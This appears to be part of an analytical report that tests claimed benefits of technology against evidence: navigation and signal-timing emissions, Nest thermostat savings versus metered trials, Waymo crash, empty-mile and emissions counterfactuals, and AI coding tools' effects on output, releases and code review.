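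Many drivers who follow an app never learn how long the trip would have taken without it. Goodwin's figures come from road improvements that every driver could notice, so drivers probably respond less to navigation. Arora and colleagues also simulated pandemic traffic and expect larger savings in normal congestion. The calculation therefore doesn't prove that navigation raises emissions, but whether it does depends on how much more people drive. The emissions total also leaves out the time drivers save.

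Google reports a much smaller saving for Project Green Light, in which its AI studies traffic patterns and recommends new signal timings to city engineers. It estimates that the project avoided 13,000 tonnes in 2025, at about 540 junctions that some 220 million vehicles cross each month. For each junction, Google collects vehicle movements for at least three weeks before and after the change and runs them through a US Department of Energy fuel model. Google mentions no comparison junctions. Without them, school holidays, roadworks or weather could explain part of any change.

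Google added about 420 of the 540 junctions during 2025. If it added them evenly over the year, the saving is about 8 grams per crossing, about what a typical petrol car emits in 30 to 40 metres. One extra kilometre of driving for every 25 to 30 crossings would cancel it. Traffic counts could hardly detect such a small change unless engineers retimed a large random selection of junctions and left similar ones alone. They would also have to count cars on the surrounding streets, because some of the extra traffic at a retimed junction will have moved there from a parallel road rather than being new.

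### How a thermostat saving becomes a total

Smart thermostats adjust heating and cooling to a household's routine. Google estimates that its Nest thermostats saved more than 190 billion kilowatt-hours of energy from 2011 to 2025, more than Malaysia's annual electricity consumption. The comparison sets fifteen years of energy savings, on heating as well as cooling, against one year of electricity use.

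To calculate the total, Google applies average percentage savings from studies in the United States and Britain to the heating and cooling hours of every Nest thermostat in use. A white paper by Google Nest (2024) puts the savings at 12% for heating and 15% for cooling. Most of that comes from eight American studies of utility bills, all from 2014 to 2016, which average 10% and 13%. Their heating savings range from 5% in Southern California to 13% in Indiana.

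The rest comes from Seasonal Savings, an optional feature that shifts the schedule slightly towards temperatures that use less energy. In dozens of large randomised trials, Google found that it cut equipment running time by an average of 4.1% for heating and 3.3% for cooling. Since 43% of users join for heating and 46% for cooling, the white paper adds 1.8 percentage points for heating and 1.5 for cooling. The 190 billion figure, however, is based on an assumption of "user opt-in" for energy-saving features. If that means all users opt in, the heating percentage behind the figure is about 14% instead of 12%, nearly a fifth too high.

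Some manufacturers use a more generous baseline, comparing actual running time with that of a home held at a constant 72°F (22°C). The U.S. Department of Energy's *Simulation-Driven Smart Thermostat Benchmarking* describes this method as simple and intuitive. Google Nest calculates that this baseline would roughly double its savings and prefers the lower figure. In 2020, about half of American households without a smart thermostat kept their heating at one temperature most of the time. The others already adjusted it, ran a programme or switched the heating on as needed, so a smart thermostat could save them less.

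### What happened in real homes

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised experiment with 1,385 Californian households that volunteered in 2012 and 2013. Recruiters found the volunteers at malls, markets and festivals. A random selection of households received an offer of a free Honeywell smart thermostat with professional installation, and installers succeeded in 73% of these homes. The control homes kept their old thermostats. Utility meters recorded electricity use hourly and gas use daily over 18 months.

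People who accept a free thermostat may differ from those who decline it, so the researchers used the random offer to isolate the device's effect. They estimated that smart thermostats cut electricity use by 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.70%, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Engineering estimates for similar Californian homes had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas.

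The gas result is strong evidence against the engineers' prediction of a 4% saving, because its margin of error runs from a saving of about 2% to an increase of about 6%. The electricity result is much weaker evidence against their prediction of a 1.3% saving, which is well within a margin of error that runs from a saving of 3.9% to an increase of 3.7%. Brandon and colleagues write that they can also reject the electricity prediction with their most detailed model, but the standard errors they report don't support this.

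Users seem to have undone the expected saving by overriding their thermostats' schedules. In logs from 372 of the thermostats, the average schedule followed official energy-saving advice, but households overrode their schedules about 1.7 times a day, usually with a setting that used more energy. When the researchers compared the control group only with households that chose efficient settings, the savings engineers had predicted reappeared. The researchers caution against reading this as cause and effect, since people choose their own settings, but it is consistent with the engineers having estimated what the device saves when its owner leaves it alone. The overrides presumably made people more comfortable, a benefit that an energy meter doesn't record.

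California may also be a poor place to look for savings. Google Nest cites survey data in which 23% of Californian households switch the heating on and off as needed, compared with 6% in the rest of the country. The experiment tested one model from 2012, though Brandon and colleagues argue that it had the core features of later models.

Google Nest and Brandon and colleagues each criticise a different kind of study for selection bias. Google Nest points out that buyers of smart thermostats are younger and richer than their neighbours, and more likely to have a baby, build an extension or buy an electric car. Their energy use rises for those reasons, and evaluators then attribute the increase to the thermostat. Brandon and colleagues argue that the studies the industry favours overstate savings, mainly because participants chose to take part. The studies they criticise include at least four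 of the eight that Google Nest relies on. Both objections are reasonable, but Google Nest's doesn't apply to an experiment that assigns thermostats at random. Brandon and colleagues also point to two studies that were more careful and found savings of 1% to 6%, well below the manufacturers' claims but above zero.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent field trials have mostly tested whether automation can move energy use away from expensive hours. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from the summer of 2019 with 2,133 thermostats in Ontario, where electricity costs more in the afternoon. The maker, Ecobee, encouraged 1,319 randomly chosen owners to switch on a feature that cools the home before the price rises and lets it warm up a little afterwards.

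The feature cut air-conditioner running time by about 44 minutes during the six peak hours and saved 1.6 to 2.2 kilowatt-hours a day. Homes were on average 0.20 to 0.25 degrees Fahrenheit further from their preferred temperature at peak times, mostly where people were at home all day. Owners seldom overrode the feature. All the homes had used a smart thermostat for at least a year, so the result shows what the feature adds to one. It doesn't contradict Brandon and colleagues, who studied what happens when a smart thermostat replaces an ordinary one. The savings were calculated from running time rather than metered.

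Blonz and colleagues carefully scale up the saving from one home to a government plan to give away 100,000 smart thermostats. After reducing the saving to allow for households that wouldn't use the feature, they estimate that the plan would cut demand by 8 to 11 megawatts between 4 and 5 pm on an average summer day, or about 100 watts per thermostat.

In Britain, the innovation charity Nesta ran a smaller trial with 58 heat-pump owners from January to April 2025, according to its account of the project. Operators changed the heating schedules remotely every weekday. Nesta's *The future of heat* reports that about 30% of heating demand moved out of the 4 to 7 pm peak, with manual overrides of only 1% to 2%. This relieves the grid, but moving demand isn't the same as reducing it, so the 30% can't be included in a total of energy saved. In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Willingness to Accept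 Discomfort*, Brown, Myers and Shaffer (2026) registered a randomised trial of automation during peak-price events that runs until June 2027.

### Checking the total against the meter

For any of these tools, an auditor can compare the claimed saving with metered use. Let *U* be the average energy use of homes with the device and *C* that of a comparison group, each measured before and after installation:

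$$\text{metered saving} = (U_{\text{before}} - U_{\text{after}}) - (C_{\text{before}} - C_{\text{after}})$$

If users cut their consumption by 10% while similar homes without the device cut theirs by 2%, the device saved 8%. The realisation rate is the metered saving divided by the claimed saving.

| Test | Claimed or predicted saving | Metered or verified saving |
|---|---|---|
| Brandon and colleagues, electricity | 1.3% | 0.09%, with a wide margin of error |
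| Brandon and colleagues, gas | 4.0% | None (use rose 1.70%) |
| Utility programme in Kingston, Ontario | 839 kWh per thermostat | 210 kWh per thermostat |

The Kingston figures come from 115 thermostats in 2021. The *Utilities Kingston/Kingston Hydro Smart Thermostat Program Evaluation Report*, for Ontario's electricity system operator (IESO), gives verified savings of 24.2 megawatt-hours out of 96.5 reported, a realisation rate of 25%. A total based on the programme's original estimate of the saving per thermostat would have been about four times the verified figure.

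Other evaluations have found savings. ETCC's *Smart Thermostat Study* covers a Californian trial of 2,207 thermostats in which organisers encouraged a random group to install one. Its consultants concluded that customers probably save electricity, though so many dropped out in the second year that the saving became harder to detect. An analysis of bills for Energy Trust, an Oregon organisation that funds energy efficiency, found savings of 13.7% on electricity and 11.8% on gas, and the electricity saving matched the organisation's earlier estimate. That electricity saving was 3,847 kilowatt-hours a year, which implies that each site used about 28,000 kilowatt-hours. A typical American home uses less than half as much, so multiplying this saving by the number of ordinary homes would give far too large a total.

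The percentage saved also depends on whether it is measured against cooling or the whole home's electricity. *The Uniform Methods Project*, an American protocol for evaluating thermostats, recommends regression analysis of bills or meter readings for the whole home. Cooling is about 20% of a home's yearly electricity in many regions, so a 10% saving on cooling is a 2% saving on the home's electricity, and Google Nest's 15% saving on cooling would be 3%. Savings that small are easy to miss. Brandon and colleagues would have needed roughly 24,000 homes, about seventeen times as many as they had, for a good chance of detecting a 1.3% saving in electricity.

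Because metering is slow, a group of utilities in the American Northwest hoped to estimate savings from thermostat data alone. Gage, Koliner and Shaban (2021), in *Northwest Smart Thermostat Research Study*, tested this on about 1,000 thermostats by comparing savings estimated from running times with savings in the owners' bills. The two barely correlated. One reason was that the data began only when the thermostat was installed, so they didn't show how the household had heated its home before. Ordinary changes in people's lives also obscured the savings. Buying an electric car or renovating added 700 to 1,100 kilowatt-hours a year, and an extra occupant eliminated all detectable savings.

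Gage and colleagues did find savings in the bills after removing homes with such changes and using later buyers of thermostats as the comparison group. Homes with gas heating used 5% less gas, and 73 homes with heat pumps used 4.5% less electricity, though the heat pump estimate is imprecise. The gas-heated homes also used 2.4% more electricity, perhaps because their fans or air conditioners ran longer. The gas saving avoids about 230 kilograms of carbon dioxide a year. If gas plants emitting 400 grams per kilowatt-hour supply the extra electricity, it adds back about 90 kilograms, which an assessment of gas use alone would miss.

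Google could run the same test on its routes by offering the feature to a random half of drivers and comparing the two groups' total fuel use over a year, which would capture any extra trips. Randomising whole towns would be better still, because rerouted cars also change the traffic for comparison drivers in the same town.

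## Robotaxis: safer trips, empty miles and the trips they replace

A navigation app changes the route a driver takes, while a robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, can replace the whole journey. The main benefits operators report are that their cars crash less often than human drivers and, because they are electric, have no exhaust emissions.

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

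### The crash comparison

Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,020 injury crashes. Its own cars had about 180, regardless of fault, which is 841 (82%) fewer. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction is 55 crashes, or 95%. The reduction varies widely by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
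|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles colliding side to side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the total miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It then adjusts for crashes that aren't reported to the police, which federal researchers estimate are 32% of injury crashes. This adjustment raises the human injury rate by nearly half. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes.

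Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the 82% reduction would be 74%. The figure for serious injuries includes no such allowance.

The choice of benchmark matters more for individual cities. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so Waymo's rate is 90% lower in San Francisco but 65% lower in Los Angeles.

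Newer cars explain very little of the gap in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars with modern safety aids. These figures don't show how much of the gap is due to drunk drivers, who are also included in the human average.

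Nobody has a comparable benchmark for sober drivers or taxi drivers, because public data don't show how many miles they drive. The existing benchmark also ignores time of day. Late-night driving is more dangerous, so if robotaxis do more of it than other cars, Waymo's estimated reduction is too low.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) checks the pattern without needing mileage data. It compares the mix of crash types among all driverless operators that report crashes to the federal regulator with the mix among human drivers. If robotaxis avoid one type of crash especially well, that type will make up a smaller share of their crashes. The results agree with Waymo's on which types of crash its cars avoid best, but they can't show how far the overall crash rate has fallen.

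There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less per mile, but the evidence for how many crashes they have prevented is much weaker. In September, Waymo (2026) used its figure of 841 crashes prevented to estimate injuries prevented, cautiously assuming that each crash would have hurt at least one person. But that figure depends on the assumption that, without Waymo, people would have driven all 271.3 million miles. They wouldn't have, because the cars were empty for much of that distance and some passengers would have travelled without a car.

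### Miles with nobody aboard

California's Public Utilities Commission requires robotaxi operators to report their miles in three parts: waiting for a request, driving to a pick-up, and carrying passengers. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* adds up Waymo's filings from August 2023 to December 2025, which cover 13.8 million trips and 86 million miles. The cars had a passenger aboard for 53.6% of those miles. The share was 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55% to 57% from mid-2025.

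The figures in the filings have since improved a little. Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles them, lists 28.1 million Waymo miles for April to June 2026. The cars drove 26% of those miles while waiting or repositioning and 15% on the way to a pick-up, so 41% were empty. Some filings are redacted, so the totals are minimums.

If a share *d* of all miles is empty, the miles with a passenger are the remaining 1 − *d*. To carry a passenger one mile, the fleet therefore has to drive

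$$\frac{1}{1-d}\ \text{miles}$$

| Service | Empty share | Miles driven per mile with a passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Human-driven ride-hailing, older estimate | over 40% | over 1.67 |
| Waymo in California, 2023 to 2025 | 46.4% | 1.87 |
| Waymo in California, April to June 2026 | 41% | 1.70 |
| Zoox in California, June 2026 | 56.7% | 2.31 |

The figure for Zoox, a smaller rival owned by Amazon, also comes from Platform Aeronaut. The multiplier rises quickly as the empty share grows, so Zoox drives about a third more miles than Waymo for the same ride.

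The older estimate for ride-hailing, which Abdelhalim cites from a 2019 study, changes what counts as extra traffic. Uber and Lyft drivers also cruise between fares, so a robotaxi that replaces an Uber adds almost no driving. Replacing a private car adds about 70% more driving, although that car might have circled for a parking space.

Popular statistics can leave out empty miles. Our World in Data's (2025) indicator of robotaxi use in California, for example, multiplies passengers by distance and excludes empty cars by definition. It reasonably measures how much people use the service, but not how much traffic the service causes. Abdelhalim found about 1.4 passengers per trip, which averages out to 0.75 people per robotaxi over all miles, including empty ones, compared with 1 for a person driving alone.

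David Zipper, a transport writer, told Streetsblog California (2026) that empty miles "seem to counteract the safety claims" of robotaxi companies. He has a point about congestion, but the injury figures don't support him. Counting only the miles driven with a passenger raises Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 1.14 injury crashes per million miles, which is still 70% below the human benchmark of 3.77 for all driving. The advantage would disappear only if the empty share reached 82%.

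### What riders would otherwise have done

The best survey of displaced trips covers human-driven ride-hailing and predates the pandemic. In 2018 and 2019, researchers at the University of California, Davis, tracked how Californians travelled and asked Uber and Lyft users what those rides had replaced. Streetsblog California (2024) reported that 47% of the trips replaced public transport, a shared car, walking or cycling, and that almost 6% would not have happened otherwise. 48 Hills (2024), a San Francisco news site, reported that riders gave up public transport more often than any other option. The remaining 47% or so of trips presumably replaced private cars and taxis.

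A Waymo representative told a panel that the company wants to be an alternative to owning a car and won't pull people from public transport, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). The article notes that Uber and Lyft made the same promises. *Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco* found that robotaxi trips were more common in walkable, dense districts with a mix of shops and homes. People in those places have the best alternatives to a car, although they also make more trips of every kind.

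YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) offers some direct evidence on whether robotaxis replace other ride-hailing. It uses emailed receipts to compare 268 established Uber customers who started using Waymo with 9,493 who never did. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate in both groups, while the Waymo users' total ride-hailing trips, including Waymo, rose 11%. So their Waymo rides seem to have added to their Uber rides, and either replaced travel by other means or were trips they would not otherwise have taken.

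The 268 were unusually heavy users who chose to try Waymo, and their Uber use might have grown without Waymo. In documents that Streetsblog NYC (2026) examined, Uber similarly claims that Waymo's arrival in a city added to Uber trips, but it has an interest in persuading investors of that. The consultancy BCG expects robotaxis in China to replace a large share of ride-hailing and also to attract trips that people now make in other ways.

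An operator could settle much of this by asking a random sample of passengers at the end of their ride how they would have travelled without it.

### The emissions of a four-mile ride

In the California filings, all of Waymo's miles count as zero-emission. The cars have no tailpipe emissions, but power stations emit carbon dioxide to charge them, and they use electricity on empty miles too.

The average Waymo ride in California is 3.9 miles. For a four-mile ride, the car drives 6.8 miles in all. If it uses 0.45 kilowatt-hours per mile, including its computers, and the extra electricity comes from gas plants emitting 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the ride emits about 1,220 grams. A petrol car emits roughly 400 grams per mile, and a private electric car might use 0.3 kilowatt-hours per mile. The table leaves out emissions from making the vehicles.

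| Without the robotaxi, the passenger would have | Emissions of that choice | Effect of the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Taken a petrol taxi that is empty just as often | 2,720 g | Saves 1,500 g |
| Driven their own petrol car | 1,600 g | Saves 380 g |
| Driven their own electric car | 480 g | Adds 740 g |
| Cycled, stayed at home or taken a bus that runs anyway | 0 g | Adds 1,220 g |

The car, the battery and the route are the same in every row. If private petrol cars are the only cars that robotaxis replace, 76% of rides have to replace a petrol car trip for the service to break even on emissions. The Davis survey suggests the share is about 47%, and at that level the average ride adds 470 grams.

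A cleaner grid changes the result. At 200 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same ride emits 610 grams, and the service saves 140 grams per ride if 47% of rides replace petrol cars. If those rides replace petrol taxis instead of private cars, the service roughly breaks even on electricity generated entirely from gas. An operator can influence whether its service raises or lowers emissions by adding clean power to the grid or cutting empty miles, but it can't tell which it does without knowing how its passengers would otherwise have travelled.

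### The same question for crashes

The number of crashes prevented also depends on the counterfactual. The next table redoes Waymo's calculation for all 271.3 million miles, assuming that 41% of miles in every city are empty, as in California.

| What the rides replaced | Injury crashes prevented |
|---|---|
| Human-driven taxis that are empty just as often | 841 |
| Private cars on every ride | about 420 |
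| Private cars on 47% of rides, and no car on the rest | about 100 |
| No car on any ride | None (about 180 added) |

Waymo's published figure is the top row. The third row uses the old ride-hailing survey and is probably too low, because it ignores the danger people avoid when they take a robotaxi instead of cycling or walking beside traffic. It also treats a share of trips as a share of miles. Still, the range is wide, and the per-mile comparison can't narrow it. The service prevents injury crashes on balance only if more than about 30% of the miles with a passenger replace private driving.

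The third row can also be used to weigh injuries against carbon. With gas power and the same mix of replaced trips, a million robotaxi miles would add about 69 tonnes of emissions and prevent about 0.37 injury crashes. That is around 185 tonnes per crash prevented, about as much as twelve average Americans emit in a year. Many people would accept that trade-off, at least when the injury is serious, but a carbon-only assessment would not show it. In the second row, where every ride replaces a private petrol car, the service reduces both emissions and injuries.

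Counting only injuries leaves out the traffic that robotaxis add. If Waymo's trips matched the mix in the survey, its 28.1 million miles in California between April and June 2026 replaced fewer than 8 million miles of private driving and added about 20 million miles to the roads. *A Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Model for Ride-Hailing* (2026) puts all ride-hailing at a single-digit percentage of traffic overall and more in city centres, so robotaxis are unlikely to be a main cause of congestion yet. But Waymo's trips in California rose 89% in a year, and any delay falls on people who aren't riding in the cars, including bus passengers.

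### Lending households a chauffeur

Researchers have tried to observe how people might travel with self-driving cars before such cars went on sale to private owners. In 2017, Harb, Xiao and colleagues gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area 60 hours of a chauffeur's time in one week (*Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, 2018). The chauffeur drove the participant's own car and could run errands alone, as a self-driving car might. Miles travelled rose 83% compared with the weeks before and after, and the chauffeur was alone in the car for 21% of the extra miles.

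A larger experiment followed in the Sacramento region between August 2019 and March 2020. Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, invited 862 households, recruited 50 and finished with 43 when the pandemic interrupted the study. Thirty-four of the 43 had a chauffeur for one week and nine had one for two weeks. Phone apps and trackers in the cars recorded their travel.

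Miles travelled rose 60%, and nearly half of the increase came from trips with only the chauffeur aboard. Often the chauffeur was driving home after dropping someone off, to avoid paying for parking. Household members made hardly any more trips, but their trips were 17% longer. Their use of public transport fell 70%, ride-hailing 55% and cycling 38%. Walking fell 10%, though that could be due to chance.

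The increase was largest among those who had travelled least. Households with retired people travelled 121% more miles, and older and disabled participants said they could go out at night or make long journeys. An assessor who counts those miles only as traffic and emissions leaves out much of the technology's benefit.

The 60% could be too high or too low. Having a chauffeur for a week is a novelty, and one retired woman in the earlier experiment admitted using hers partly because she had one. The Sacramento households all owned cars, and 88% of the adults had degrees, compared with 29% in the region. On the other hand, a self-driving car would be available for more than 60 hours a week, and some participants in the earlier experiment felt guilty about sending a person to deal with their laundry.

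These experiments are also better evidence about self-driving cars that people own than about robotaxis, because the households paid for fuel and parking but not for the chauffeur, whereas a robotaxi passenger pays for every ride. If a household with its own self-driving car drives 60% more, its emissions rise unless the new car emits at least 37.5% less per mile. Switching from petrol to electricity would be enough in the four-mile example, but a household that already had an electric car would emit more. If the car crashed as rarely per mile as a Waymo, a household driving 60% more would still have about 70% fewer injury crashes.

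### Bus fares and drivers' pay

San Diego's transit board filed a protest to slow Waymo's entry into the city, according to The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* (2026). Waymo carried at least 6.7 million passengers in California from April to June 2026. As a rough estimate, if one in five would otherwise have paid a $2.50 transit fare, public transport lost about $3.3 million that quarter. That is small next to the budgets of the agencies in Los Angeles and San Francisco, but the loss would matter more if robotaxis kept growing at their current rate. A bus costs about the same to run with fewer passengers, and service cuts also hurt passengers who never took a robotaxi.

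Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to an analysis by the data company Gridwise described in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). In Atlanta, a drivers' union blames Waymo for falling pay, as reported in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026).

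Both accounts are before-and-after comparisons, and YipitData's receipts suggest that something besides Waymo changed, since Uber trips also fell among customers who had never used Waymo. Waymo could still lower drivers' pay by holding down fares, even for people who don't ride with it. A better test would compare cities where Waymo has started operating with similar ones where it hasn't, over the same months.

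The opposing view comes from the Eno Center for Transportation, a research organisation in Washington. In *Of Shared Roadways, Platforms, and Benefits*, Truslow and Higgins (2026) argue that human drivers gain if they compete with robotaxis for trips on the same app, because they keep their access to customers. Atlanta complicates this argument, because Waymo launched there through Uber's app and the union's complaint comes from that city. Drivers who keep their access to customers could still get fewer trips or a lower price for each.

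An assessor who counts drivers' lost pay also has to track where that money goes. Some of it goes to passengers as lower fares or to Waymo, so it is a transfer, not a loss to society as a whole. The size of the remaining loss depends on whether the drivers find other work and what it pays. On the panel, the Waymo representative said that drivers hadn't disappeared from Phoenix after five years of robotaxis, but didn't mention what they earn.

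## AI coding tools: more code, and the review and maintenance that follow

Companies that make or adopt AI coding tools usually report activity, such as hours saved, lines written or changes completed. These figures describe early steps in producing software. A developer saves edits in batches called commits and gathers them into a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to a project's shared code. A colleague reviews the pull request and merges it if it's good enough. The team periodically publishes a numbered version, called a release, which people may or may not install. A figure from an early step measures the benefit only if the gain lasts through the later steps.

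### Hours saved on a task

The first AI coding tools suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomised trials of such a tool at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, covering 4,867 developers. Those who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error of about 6% to 46%.

A smaller trial from early 2025 pointed the other way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list 246 real tasks from their own projects and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to speed them up, Fortune reported. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Yet according to Dubach's online review of the evidence, the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

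That result came from older tools. In February, METR (2026) published data from a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and 47 newcomers in 4% less, though both margins of error include zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Other developers declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Those who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

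In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The 2025 trial is a reason to distrust both estimates, but the gap between them makes sense. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. Measured by speed, AI saved nine hours. But if the researcher would not have built it by hand, the dashboard was worth less than ten hours of work, and the benefit is somewhere between zero and nine hours.

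### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at each step for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting code. It distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that work alone and return a finished pull request.

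Developers often adopt a new tool when they are busy, so a before-and-after comparison would attribute the extra work of a busy period to the tool. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similar developer who had opened a pull request at the same time one year earlier. The one-year gap makes it less likely that the comparison developers were using AI undetected. The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial burst of experimentation had passed.

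| Step | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

Developers who adopt newer tools usually keep the older ones, so the last column adds up separate estimates (36 + 109 + 34 for commits), which come from different groups of adopters.

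Some of the drop at the top of the table reflects only AI's tendency to write wordier code than people do. The drop from commits to releases is harder to dismiss. To check their method, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. Commits settled at about their old level among people who bought a paid GitHub subscription, and at 23% above it among those who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software. Busy spells could therefore account for some of the 109%, but not most of it.

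The percentages are averages across developers, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 20 to 40. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, who make about three-quarters of all commits. Weighting developers by their number of commits lowers the 109% average to about 70%.

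Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a "weak link" model. Each step combines the output of the step below with human work, such as reviewing and testing, and neither can easily stand in for the other. If output at one step rises by a factor *A* and the human work at the next step stays the same, output there rises by

$$\left[\,0.75\,A^{-3} + 0.25\,\right]^{-1/3}$$

They chose the weights and exponents that best fit the autocomplete figures. Starting from 3.28 times as many lines, the formula gives 1.54 times as many files, then 1.30 times as many commits and, after three more steps, 1.09 times as many releases, compared with a measured 1.10. If *A* is infinite at the first step, so that code takes no effort to write, releases rise by only about 9%.

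The model is rough, fitted to only five data points, and it assumes that developers don't spend the time they save on reviewing or releasing. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, more than the model allows even with unlimited code, so they must also help with the later steps. This is some reason to expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as tools improve. Everyone in the sample had adopted their tool by the end of 2025, before most of the AI models now in use came out.

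The release figure is also the least certain in the table. Most developers published nothing in the weeks before adoption, so Demirer and colleagues had to exclude them from it. Releases rose 29% among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but hardly at all among users of GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex.

### From releases to users

Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four online stores to find out whether anyone used the extra software. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. Google Play had been shrinking for years but recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

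In the three stores with usage data, use didn't grow with the supply of new apps. The total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have done little for consumers. I would be more careful, because this is a trend over time without a comparison group, and ratings are a poor proxy for value. An app that a school builds for its 40 pupils may be very useful yet never receive ten ratings. Apps also compete for limited attention, so good new ones could take time to find users, and there is barely a year of data since agents arrived. Counting new apps also misses improvements to old ones. The data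 do show that the number of apps published is no longer a guide to how much new software people use.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the human steps at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

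Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%.

That is a before-and-after comparison. He and colleagues also compared how each developer's output changed after adopting AI with how output changed over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. They had enough data to do this for 451 developers who adopted AI and 113 who never did. By April 2026, AI use accounted for a 1.46-fold increase. The rest of the doubling appeared in early 2026 among both users and non-users. It could come from AI that reached everyone at once, such as automated code reviewers, or from something unrelated to AI. He and colleagues therefore place AI's effect between about 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold.

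The true gain could be below the lower end of the range. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the preferred method gives a gain of 22%, and two stricter methods give 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual threshold. Almost everyone had adopted AI by 2026, which left few people to compare with. But 36 of the 113 people counted as non-users had written at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-authored, which would make the estimated gain too small.

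When a company sets a target, employees may hit it without doing more, for instance by splitting one change into three. He and colleagues found no sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Gains were 44% in projects begun since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be chance. That fits METR's 2025 result, which came from developers working on mature projects.

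Demirer et al. and He et al. disagree about why the gains are growing. Demirer et al. credit better models, because commits by early Claude Code users jumped when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. He et al. found that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use and that AI users didn't pull further ahead of non-users after any release. Their test is imprecise, though, and can't detect improvements that reached everyone. The answer matters to a manager deciding whether to invest in training or wait for the next model.

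The target counted merged pull requests, and the work of checking them lay outside it.

| At the company | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

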